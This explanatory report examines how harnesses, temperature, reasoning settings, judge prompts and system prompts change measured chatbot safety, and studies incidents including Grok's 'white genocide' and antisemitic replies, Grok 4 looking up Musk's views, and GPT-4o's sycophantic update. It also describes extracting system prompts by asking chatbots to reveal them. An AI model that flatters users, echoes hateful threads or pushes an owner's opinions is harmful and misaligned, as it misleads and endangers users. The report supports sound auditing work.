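The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because the Standard harness treats every model alike. The 99.9% figure is better for judging the most Astra can do, for the same reason that testers of hacking ability give a model good tools. It is also the better guide for programmers who build on OpenAI's API with these two settings on. Neither figure applies to playing such a game with Astra in ChatGPT, unless ChatGPT handles reasoning and long conversations as one of the harnesses does.

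It is easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites 99.9%, and much of the press compared that with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits it did the same. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

The two scores don't isolate the effect of a single setting either. The adapter changes two things at once, and the runs also differed in reasoning effort, which was at its maximum for the 62.7% and at "high" for the 99.9%. Effort seems to matter little by comparison, since The Next Web reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with effort set to "none". If that setting really leaves the model without hidden reasoning, the adapter had little reasoning to keep, and much of the gain must have come from how it handles the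 conversation.

### Temperature and reasoning

Nearly all of these experiments ran at temperature 0. Neumann and colleagues, Litvak and Gringras all used it where they could, so that repeated runs would give nearly the same answer. This is good practice for isolating the effect of another setting, but it means they measured each model's most likely answer, which may not be the one users get.

The effect of temperature depends on how often the model refuses. As a simplified example, suppose that a model's first word decides whether it refuses a request, and that it refuses 60% of the time at temperature 1. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds of refusal, from 1.5 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, so the model refuses 69% of the time. At temperature 0 it always refuses. A tester using temperature 0 would therefore report a 100% refusal rate for a request that 4 in 10 users would get an answer to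 at temperature 1. If the model instead refused 99.9% of the time, the choice of temperature would make almost no difference.

This may be why Wang and colleagues saw so little effect when they varied the temperature on BBQ and HellaSwag, where models answer most questions correctly and presumably with confidence. Their result is less reassuring for borderline requests, which a model might either answer or refuse and which safety testers care about most.

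Testers cannot set the temperature for some models, such as GPT-5.2, and can learn how much those models' answers vary only by asking the same question many times. Gringras had to leave the temperature setting out of requests to GPT-5.2. Dropping that model from the analysis hardly changed the map-reduce effect (−7.4 points, compared with −7.3), but the small effects of ReAct and multi-agent were no longer significant.

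The evidence on how reasoning affects safety is mixed. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports the same safety tests for a thinking and a non-thinking version. The two answered similar shares of harmful requests, 7% and 5% respectively. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks that require several steps and tools, the rates were 14% and 4%. Reasoning may have made the model more willing to do harm. It may also have made the model better at completing tasks, which would raise its AgentHarm score because a model that accepts a criminal request but fails to carry it out scores much like one that refuses. The two versions may also not be the same model with reasoning turned on or off.

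xAI reports that the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Grok 4 Fast both answered harmful requests at a rate of 0.00. The refusal policy in the system prompt had already reduced both rates to zero, so the result can't show whether reasoning raises or lowers them. In the Grok 4 model card, xAI says that the model reasons explicitly about the policy when it is in the prompt, which lets it refuse more precisely. If so, a product that switched to a non-reasoning mode under heavy traffic could lose some of the benefit of its system prompt.

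Gringras added an instruction to reason step by step and changed nothing else. On 200 questions, the change in safe or correct answers ranged from −0.4 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to +5.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras also cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which longer chains of reasoning made 13 models less safe. These results don't necessarily conflict, because reasoning helps a model recognize a trick question about stereotypes, but it may also lead a model to justify complying with a harmful request or to write out dangerous details as it reasons.

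### How large is the measurement noise?

A 7-point effect means little if the measurement varies by 20 points. In many safety tests, another language model judges whether each answer is harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge's instructions.

Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer under each of 12 prompts, which all used the same definition of harm. The prompts told it either to go through an answer claim by claim or to judge the whole, and either gave it the role of an expert or did not. Each of the four combinations had three wordings meant to be equivalent.

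The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's prompt, a difference of 24.2 points on the same answers. Rewording alone, among prompts of the same type, moved the share by up to 20.1 points. One set of wordings, including one that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" rather than a "senior AI safety evaluator", consistently produced harsher judgments of DeepSeek. For comparison, with 400 requests and a rate near 25%, the ordinary margin of error from the choice of requests is about 4 points either way.

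The swing for GPT-4.1 was only 2.1 points, compared with an average of 13.4 over the six models. The judge's verdicts varied less for models that rarely gave borderline answers. The swing also depended on the subject of the request. It was 39.6 points for answers to requests involving copyright, probably because it is debatable whether paraphrasing a protected text does harm, while every version of the judge agreed that none of the answers to harassment requests were harmful. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under all 12 prompts, but the order of the models in the middle changed often. Zhang had no human ratings to check against, so we can't tell which of the prompts was right.

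Effects smaller than the 24-point swing can still be real. In an experiment that changes one setting, the same judge with the same instructions scores both sets of answers, so a harsh judge raises both rates. The swing does rule out comparing rates from different reports. If a developer reports that its model gave harmful answers to 13% of requests and an outside tester finds 37%, they may have judged identical answers differently.

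Several effects in these experiments don't depend on a judge. The email agents answered 1 or 0, and the ARC-AGI-3 games record whether the player completed a level. About 81% of the answers in the scaffold study were multiple choice, which a program can check against a key. Refusal rates like those xAI reports are the most likely to be affected by the judge's wording, since a model does the grading and the model card doesn't include the grading prompt.

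Using the same judge for every condition can still give misleading results if the setting changes the style of the answers as well as their content. For example, agents in a scaffold tend to reason at length before they refuse, and a crude scoring method can mistake that for partial compliance. Gringras calculated that scoring refusals by keywords instead of with a model would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. A bug in another scoring program produced a false 48-point gap between two conditions, which Gringras found by reading the raw answers next to their scores.

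The form of the question can matter as much as the judge. Gringras put 220 questions to five models, both as multiple choice and as open questions. On the sycophancy questions, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion was 33.7% with multiple choice and 53.3% with open questions. GPT-5.2 scored best with multiple choice and Opus 4.6 with open questions. The two forms also needed different scoring methods, so the 20-point gap reflects both a change in the models' behaviour and a change in scoring. Chat users mostly ask open questions, so a tester studying how a product treats them would do better to start with open questions and to run the comparison under two or three judge prompts to check whether the direction of the difference stays the same.

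## Incidents traced to configuration

Unlike experiments, incidents show what happened after a company changed a product people were already using. In six cases from 2025 and 2026, a chatbot or coding agent misbehaved and its developer then explained why.

The table shows which layer each developer blamed. The last column shows whether an API test with no tools and no system prompt from the tester would have found the fault.

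| Case | Layer at fault, by the company's account | Duration | Would a bare API test have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, February 2025 | Search instructions in the system prompt | Brief | No |
| Grok on X, May 2025 | System prompt of the reply bot | A few hours | No |
| Grok on X, July 2025 | Code that fed old instructions to the reply bot | 16 hours | No |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | The model's own habit, once it could search | Up to six days | No, but a test with search might have |
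| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | The model version | About five days | Only on the new version, with a test for sycophancy |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Reasoning effort, context handling, system prompt | 34, 15 and 4 days | No |

### Two edits to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, users of Grok 3 found that its search instructions told it to ignore sources naming Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the edit, saying that an employee had "pushed the change because they thought it would help" and that xAI reversed it once users reported it (The Decoder, 2025). *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) adds that Babuschkin described the change as unapproved. Users could read the instruction because xAI did not stop Grok from repeating its prompt. Someone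 who saw only Grok's answers would have had to notice that the two names were missing.

On 14 May 2025, another edit led Grok's reply bot on X to answer unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that one user had asked about a baseball player's salary and another had asked how often HBO had changed its name. According to SpaceDaily, when a user asked the bot about its obsession, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but xAI largely confirmed this one.

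xAI said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that the person had got around its code review for prompt changes. It promised further checks and soon began publishing its prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

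Of the six cases, this is the best evidence that a prompt edit alone can cause harm. The replies began after the edit and stopped after xAI reversed it, and their subject matched the instructions in the edit. It's hard to think of another cause that fits. In the same week, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, but when The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

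### Sixteen hours in July

On 8 July 2025 Grok's reply bot on X praised Adolf Hitler, made generalisations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". X froze the bot's account that evening, though people could still chat with Grok privately, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported. xAI apologised and said the root cause was an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", independent of the underlying language model, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. Maginative reported that the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and xAI says it was active for 16 hours.

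To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour stopped. In the statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it blamed three passages. One encouraged the bot to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending the politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI says the instruction about tone led the bot to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. The fault therefore depended on the conversation as well as the instructions, so a tester who pasted the three passages into an API request and asked a polite question might have seen nothing unusual.

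xAI had changed something else within the same few days. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI risks, told Fortune (2025) that Grok's system prompt had changed on Monday 7 July, while PolitiFact puts an update to the published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend. The new text told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Willison at first guessed that these lines were the root of the problem. Four days after the posts, xAI blamed the other three passages, which were missing from its public repository. Outsiders who had done the sensible thing and read the published prompt had been studying the wrong text.

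xAI's account may be right, but it published no figures from its ablations, so nobody else can say how often the bot turned hateful with each passage in place, or whether the published lines made things worse.

People also disagree about how much of this the prompt caused. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt update, because he said a prompt tweak can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Willison thought that even if the prompt triggered the behaviour, this suggested that xAI had a looser approach to safety than other companies.

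These views are more compatible than they seem. The edit can explain why the posts began on 8 July and not a week earlier, while the model's training explains why three fairly mild sentences were enough. Those sentences don't mention Jews or Hitler, whereas the May edit itself supplied the topic. An experiment could separate the two influences by giving several companies' models the same sentences and the same hostile threads. Bicking's claim about other models is plausible, but he offered no such test.

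### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of this. Users soon noticed that when they asked it for an opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for what Musk had said. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, bought a subscription and reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning included a search for posts from Musk's account, and it answered "Israel".

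The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own previously reported views and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ignored the request for a one-word answer, ran five searches and produced a comparison table.

The system prompt text that Grok repeated to Willison didn't mention Musk, and neither did its instructions for the search tool. The prompt included an instruction to find sources representing all parties. Willison guessed that Grok treated Musk's views as relevant when asked for its own because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July. It also described a related fault in which Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it.

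xAI changed the prompt in response. It told the model to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of past versions of Grok, Musk or xAI, and not to trust outside sources about its own identity. These edits were a stopgap. A developer's comment in the prompt, which The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported on 13 July, said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

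Unlike the two incidents on X, this one was not caused by an edit, and the prompt was involved only in the fix. The fault depended on the search tool. A bare request to Grok 4 through the API could not have triggered a search, so the test would have recorded an opinion, or a refusal to give one, without showing where the product got its opinions. A tester who switched on search might well have found the fault without knowing the product's prompt, though a single run could have missed it.

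The remedy also made Grok harder to test because its configuration was changing. xAI added text to the prompt of X's "Ask Grok" feature on 12 July, then deleted some text and added more on 15 July, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users see system prompts. An audit that ran from 11 to 16 July would have tested several configurations under one name.

### A model update at OpenAI

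Fixing a fault by editing the prompt doesn't prove that the prompt caused it, as OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o shows. OpenAI began rolling out an update to ChatGPT's version of the model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

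By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gives no figures for how much the prompt edit helped on its own.

The fault was in training. Developers train a model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Its early assessment is that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also says that users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. In those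 cases, the product's settings would be adding to the sycophancy that comes from the model.

Whether an API test would have caught this depends on which model the API served. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, points out that ChatGPT ran a custom GPT-4o that had already had five major updates. A researcher who requested an older, pinned version through the API would have tested a model that ChatGPT no longer used. The API endpoint meant to follow ChatGPT might have served the new model.

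Even with the right model, the tester would have needed a test that could detect sycophancy. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of ChatGPT users, under real production settings, and they seemed to like it. The company's automated evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those it required for a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them. OpenAI would probably have learned more about sycophancy by sending the bare model a few hundred quarrels from a Reddit forum than it did from the trial with real users.

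### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, is the fullest account of settings harming a product. Users of Claude Code had complained for weeks that its quality had fallen, in ways that differed from person to person. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, none of which affected the model's weights or the API.

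On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users could raise the effort, and Anthropic added notices about this, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

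Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the change to clear reasoning on every later turn as well, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

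**Length limit.** On 16 April, the day it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss in performance. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

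InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) calls the three changes overlapping, but by Anthropic's dates only the first two overlapped. None of the three was in effect between 10 and 16 April. Anyone who judged Opus 4.7 in Claude Code during its first four days was using it with an instruction that made it worse.

The 3% drop is the only measured loss in the post, and the evidence for it is limited. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say whether it means percentage points. A company that runs many evaluations should expect some scores to fall by chance, though chance is less likely here because both models lost the same amount. There are no published figures for the effort change or the bug, both of which lasted much longer and probably did more harm.

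Some Anthropic staff used a test version of Claude Code instead of the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid a bug, one even when staff tested public builds. Early on, neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems customers were reporting. Anthropic now says that more of its staff will use the exact public build and that it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt.

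A bare API test would not have revealed the three faults, because the API was unaffected. But two of them would have been easy to study through the API. Claude Code sends its effort level to the API as a parameter, so a tester could have run the same coding tasks at high and medium effort. The tester could also have run them with and without the line about length. The third fault was a bug in what the scaffold sent back to the model on each turn, and finding it would have required running Claude Code itself and leaving it idle for an hour.

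### Controls, and the incidents nobody reports

Each of these explanations comes from the company responsible, which had an interest in naming a cause that sounded small and already fixed. None of the companies released data that would let outsiders check its explanation against a control.

The New York Times used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the 16 May prompt, but named the left when given the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.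 A version sold to businesses without these prompts gave much more neutral answers.

This is good evidence that the published prompts changed Grok's politics, but weaker evidence about the antisemitic posts. The three passages that xAI blamed aren't in the public record of its prompts, so replaying that record can't recreate the bot of 8 July.

A more basic limit is that the public hears only about conspicuous failures. Grok's worst replies appeared on X, where anyone could screenshot them. Claude Code's decline was harder to see, and Anthropic says that in early March it could not easily tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. A prompt edit that made a chatbot slightly worse at advising on medicines might never make the news. Scarso and colleagues caught the unannounced change in Grok's ratings of pseudo-science in November 2025 only because they had run an exploratory test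 two weeks earlier. So we can't estimate from these six cases how often an edit does harm, or learn anything about the edits that helped.

Routine monitoring could find some of the less obvious incidents. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test for this purpose. The auditor asks a chatbot a set of open questions about a topic, several times each, and repeats the exercise later. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averages each batch and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the batches many times, measuring the similarity again each time. If the real batches are less alike than nearly all the shuffled ones, the chatbot's answers have changed.

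In a trial with Grok 4's real system prompt, the test flagged all 37 pairs of batches in which the prompts differed and none of the 13 in which they were the same. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than the detections, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag none of 13 unchanged pairs about half of the time. Kröger and Barkett also used simpler prompts to have models secretly favour a conspiracy theory while answering general political questions. For each model, the test missed at most one of the roughly 62 altered pairs.

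The test can't show whether a change came from an edited prompt or a new model version, or whether it is for the worse. An auditor who checked 20 topics every day at the same threshold should expect about one false alarm a day. The test would also have to run on the product itself, since running it on the API would have detected neither episode on X. The May edit lasted only a few hours, so even a daily check of the reply bot could have missed it.

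## Published system prompts and what they leave out

Developers can spare testers some guesswork by publishing their products' system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine large developers, credits only Anthropic and xAI with doing this. Both companies' published prompts leave out a good deal, and outsiders have few ways to check that they match the prompts in use.

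### What Anthropic and xAI publish

Anthropic began publishing system prompts on 26 August 2024, when Alex Albert, its head of developer relations, announced that the company would log changes to the default prompts of Claude's website and phone apps. He added that these prompts do not affect the API (Tech.co, *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*). The first release covered three models, and each prompt was dated 12 July 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*).

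By 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index, the log covered 13 models. The institute counted 25 versions of the prompts, or roughly one a month. Seven models had a single version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had four. The count may be slightly off, because the institute lists three versions for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, mentions two, dated 15 October 2025 and 18 January 2026. By September 2026, when he wrote that post, Anthropic had split the log into an index and a page for each model.

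xAI first published its prompts on 16 May 2025, two days after Grok's "white genocide" replies. It uses GitHub, a site where programmers share code and where every change to a file leaves a dated record. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), an article on a Chinese developer site, lists what the first release covered: the chat assistant, the DeepSearch research mode, the "Grok Explain" feature on X and the reply bot. xAI later added the prefixes that it puts in front of API requests. Its licence lets anyone reuse the texts, and xAI had about 3,600 GitHub users bookmarking the repository by autumn 2025.

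The institute describes xAI's releases as regular but records that xAI last updated the repository in December 2025. It lists no model later than Grok 4 among the repository's contents, although it was assessing Grok 4.1. Unless xAI resumed its updates after June, the repository has no prompt for Grok 4.6, which came out in August. In April 2026, Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. That overlooks xAI's repository, though xAI had not updated it for about four months by then.

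The institute found no disclosure for the deployed models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The previous edition of its index, from Winter 2025, had reported the same for all of these except Mistral, which it did not yet cover. OpenAI does publish its Model Spec, a document of about 28,000 words on how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. Meta has promised a similar document. A tester can use the Model Spec to judge whether ChatGPT behaves as OpenAI intends, but it doesn't contain the instructions ChatGPT receives.

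### Missing versions, tools and products

Anthropic's log does not contain every prompt that the Claude apps use. According to its index page, *System prompts*, the pages for current models give one version of the core prompt, which applies in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use versions that Anthropic does not publish. An earlier wording of the index page did not mention other versions. An auditor who leaves web search on therefore can't look up the prompt Claude is using. With search off, the published version may apply, but the auditor can't be sure.

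xAI's files are templates, which create a similar uncertainty. The Grok 3 file that Volcengine reproduces contains switches. One removes the line about searching the web and X, and another adds lines about remembering earlier conversations. Two switches allow four different prompts, and a reader of the file can't tell which one a particular user's Grok received.

Published system prompts can also leave out tool descriptions, which tell the model what each tool does and how to call it, and so work much like part of the system prompt. Willison wrote in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (May 2025) that Anthropic published "most of" its prompts, and he relied on leaked texts for the tool descriptions. Anthropic's published prompts still omitted them in April 2026. Willison asked Claude Opus 4.7 to list its tools with their exact descriptions, and it named 23, including web search,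 a weather lookup and a search of past conversations.

The missing tool descriptions make the published text harder to use. The Opus 4.7 prompt instructs Claude to call a tool to resolve an ambiguity before asking the user, and to run a tool search before saying that it lacks access to something. A tester who pastes this prompt into an API request without any tools gives the model instructions it can't follow. The answers may then be less like the product's than answers from the model with no system prompt.

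Some products have no published prompt. Willison notes that Anthropic's log excludes Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The log therefore never included the April 2026 instruction that limited Claude Code's answers to 100 words, which Anthropic later linked to a drop in performance.

xAI's repository had a more serious gap in July 2025, when it lacked the three passages that the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Willison concluded that xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand was inadequate, and he suggested that the repository should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

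Even a complete archive of system prompts would leave out other things that affect a model's responses. It would not have shown OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which was a new version of the model, or the lower reasoning effort that made Claude Code worse. It would also not show which model a router chose for a given message. If xAI's input filter rejects a question about a pathogen, a reader of Grok's prompt could wrongly attribute the refusal to the policy in the prompt.

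Published prompts also come without measurements of their effects, so readers can see that Anthropic added a line but not what it changed. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025), a blog post about a prompt extracted from Claude, raises the question of whether Anthropic adds its many small fixes one at a time or in batches that it evaluates together. The prompt's text and dates don't show which. *Who Controls the Conversation?*, a study by Neumann, Pi and Singh, notes that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of their system prompts' effects.

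### Checking that a published prompt is in use

The most common check is to ask the chatbot to write out its instructions, then compare the result with the published text. The chatbot may refuse, leave parts out or make parts up. The person who posts the result may also edit it. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who has extracted prompts from Claude, described "various complications" in getting Claude to write out the text. He posted several files and had tidied some of them to make them easier to read, according to *Claude's System Prompt*. Small differences between his files and the published prompts may therefore come from his edits.

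*Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), from the community collection leaked-system-prompts, dates its extracted text to 4 May 2025, twelve days before xAI published its own. If that date is right, the text could not have been copied from xAI's release. The opening lines agree in substance, introducing the model as Grok 3 built by xAI and then listing the analysis of X profiles and uploaded files. The extracted text includes the line about searching and omits the lines about memory, which is what the published template would produce with search on and memory off. The match is good evidence that xAI published a prompt it used, though it covers only one conversation.

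Agreement between an extracted prompt and the published one is weaker evidence when the published text came first. The person who posted the extracted prompt may have copied the published one, and a newer model's training data may include older prompts. An auditor can reduce both problems by repeating the extraction from several accounts, in new chats, soon after a new prompt appears.

Differences between the published prompt and text extracted from Claude's website have also become harder to interpret. Before Anthropic's index page mentioned unpublished versions, a difference suggested that the log was wrong or out of date. Now the extracted text may just be one of the unpublished versions. The clearer wording is more honest, but it makes it almost impossible for an outsider to show that the published prompt is wrong.

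Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's prompt, but Claude Code is easier to check because users can intercept its requests, as AISI did when it built its imitation of the tool.

#### Statistical tests

An auditor can also test whether a prompt is active from the answers alone, which researchers call prompt membership inference. The auditor sends the same questions to the product and to the API, with the published text as the API's system prompt, and tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. The shuffling test that Kröger and Barkett designed to detect changes over time would work here. If the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets N times, and k of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). If none of 999 shuffles does, the p-value is 0.001.

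A low p-value shows that the product and the copy behave differently, but not that the prompt is the cause. The tools, routing or model version could also differ, and the paired audits found gaps between the API and the product for many systems. So a tester should expect a low p-value in many cases even if the developer has published the correct prompt.

A high p-value is weak evidence that the published prompt is complete, because the questions may not have triggered the missing part. Suppose a hidden instruction changes the answer to 1 question in 200. A random set of 100 questions has a 61% chance of including none of the affected ones, and the auditor would need about 600 questions for a 95% chance of including at least one. Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, for example, would leave most answers unchanged.

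Auditors can do better by looking for the effect of a particular line. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 told the model to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and Anthropic dropped this line for Opus 4.7. As an invented example, suppose API tests show that Opus 4.6 uses at least one of these words in 20% of its answers without the line and in 2% with it. If 50 answers from the website contain none of them, that result is about 25,000 times as likely with the line as without it (0.98^50 divided by 0.80^50). This would be strong evidence that the line, or something with the same effect, is active on the website, but it would be little evidence about the rest of the prompt. A tester could measure the real percentages cheaply through the API.

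#### Attestation

Attestation would let a user check which software a server loaded instead of inferring it from the model's answers. Some processors can compute a hash of the software they load. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer installed. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software the developer published. If that software includes the prompt, a match shows that the server loaded the exact prompt the developer published.

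This would be the strongest proof of the three, but the hash would need to cover all the software that assembles the prompt. xAI traced the July 2025 posts to code upstream of the bot, so a hash of the prompt file alone would have matched while the bot received extra instructions. The user would also need to know that the attested server was the one that answered. Even then, a hash of a template would not reveal the user's stored memories, which the software adds later.

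Anthropic's page about its system prompts doesn't prove that the published prompts match the ones in use. In July 2025, xAI's public files were copies that staff updated by hand, so nothing ensured that they matched the prompts on its servers.

### Does publication do what its supporters expect?

One argument for publishing system prompts is that testers can use them to rebuild the product, but the evidence for a full rebuild is poor. The institute makes a version of this argument, writing that undisclosed prompts make it difficult for outside experts to verify safety claims or replicate results. When Wang and colleagues added circulated prompts to API requests, the average accuracy gap barely changed, although those prompts may have been wrong. An official text would remove that doubt, but it would not supply the missing tools, routing and filters, and it might be the wrong version for the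 chats under test.

Published prompts are more useful for experiments on the prompt itself than for rebuilding the product. The New York Times could measure how Grok's political answers shifted between May and July 2025 because xAI had published dated copies of the prompts. It could show that the wording affected the answers without copying the rest of the product. This use is narrower than rebuilding Grok, but the evidence for it is much better.

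Published prompts also give researchers a reliable text to study. For their CHI 2026 paper, *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh collected 1,309 system prompts. Only 13 came from Anthropic and xAI. Another 170 prompts for general-purpose products came from community collections on GitHub, many of them extracted from closed systems. They could check the wording against the code only for open-source products. For a closed product, researchers have to rely on a text that the company has never confirmed.

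Another argument for publishing system prompts is that it makes edits visible, and Willison found good evidence for this. He split Anthropic's log by model and compared the texts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 line by line. The Opus 4.7 prompt had a much longer section on child safety, a new instruction to keep answers short, and new permission to decline to give a one-word answer about a contested figure. It also told the model not to give specific diet or exercise numbers to users who show signs of disordered eating.

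Edits like these could change a test result without any change to the model. For example, a benchmark that counts detailed diet plans as helpful could give the product a lower score for following the new instruction. Neumann, Pi and Singh found a larger shift in Claude's rules for fiction. Within months, the prompt went from allowing sexual or violent themes in creative work that did not directly promote harm to ruling out graphic sexual or violent content.

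The Grok repository shows that on 9 July 2025 xAI deleted a line telling the "Ask Grok" feature not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Three days later, xAI added a similar line.

But outsiders see only the edits that a company chooses to publish, so publication helps to catch unauthorised edits only if it is automatic. xAI had no public repository when an employee got the May 2025 edit past its code review. If it had kept one that was updated by hand, the employee would probably not have copied the edit into it. A repository that updated automatically from the servers could have exposed the change within minutes.

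A third argument is that ordinary users could learn what instructions the model has received. Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, quotes a notice about Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the notice, Anthropic suspended access to them on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July, and Claude knows of these events only from this text because they came after its training data ended. A user who reads the notice learns that Claude's account of the suspension comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people understand the suspension.

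A published system prompt can also explain a puzzling reply. A user with an eating disorder who asks Claude for a calorie target and gets no number might assume that Claude doesn't know, but the prompt shows that Anthropic told it not to give one. Willison has compared reading system prompts to reading warning signs, since each line suggests that something went wrong earlier. That is often a reasonable guess, but a new line could also be a precaution against something that never happened.

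Few people are likely to read the prompts closely. The nine Anthropic prompts in the CHI dataset averaged 11,714 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, and xAI's four averaged 3,212 characters. People who do read them may still misjudge how much the instructions affect a model's behavior. Neumann, Pi and Singh mention research suggesting that users can't yet understand how system prompts influence AI systems.

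### What users say they want

Neumann, Pi and Singh analyzed survey responses from 109 people about system prompts. Participants read an explanation of what system prompts are, saw real examples from Anthropic and xAI, and then answered questions about benefits, risks, transparency and control. About 43% already knew that such prompts existed, 45% had suspected it, and 12% had no idea.

Some 68% of respondents definitely wanted transparency about system prompts, 21% said it depended on the situation, and 11% did not want it. Those who said it depended mentioned medical, legal and financial advice, and cases where a chatbot refuses an innocent request. The most common reason for wanting transparency was trust, which 74% chose.

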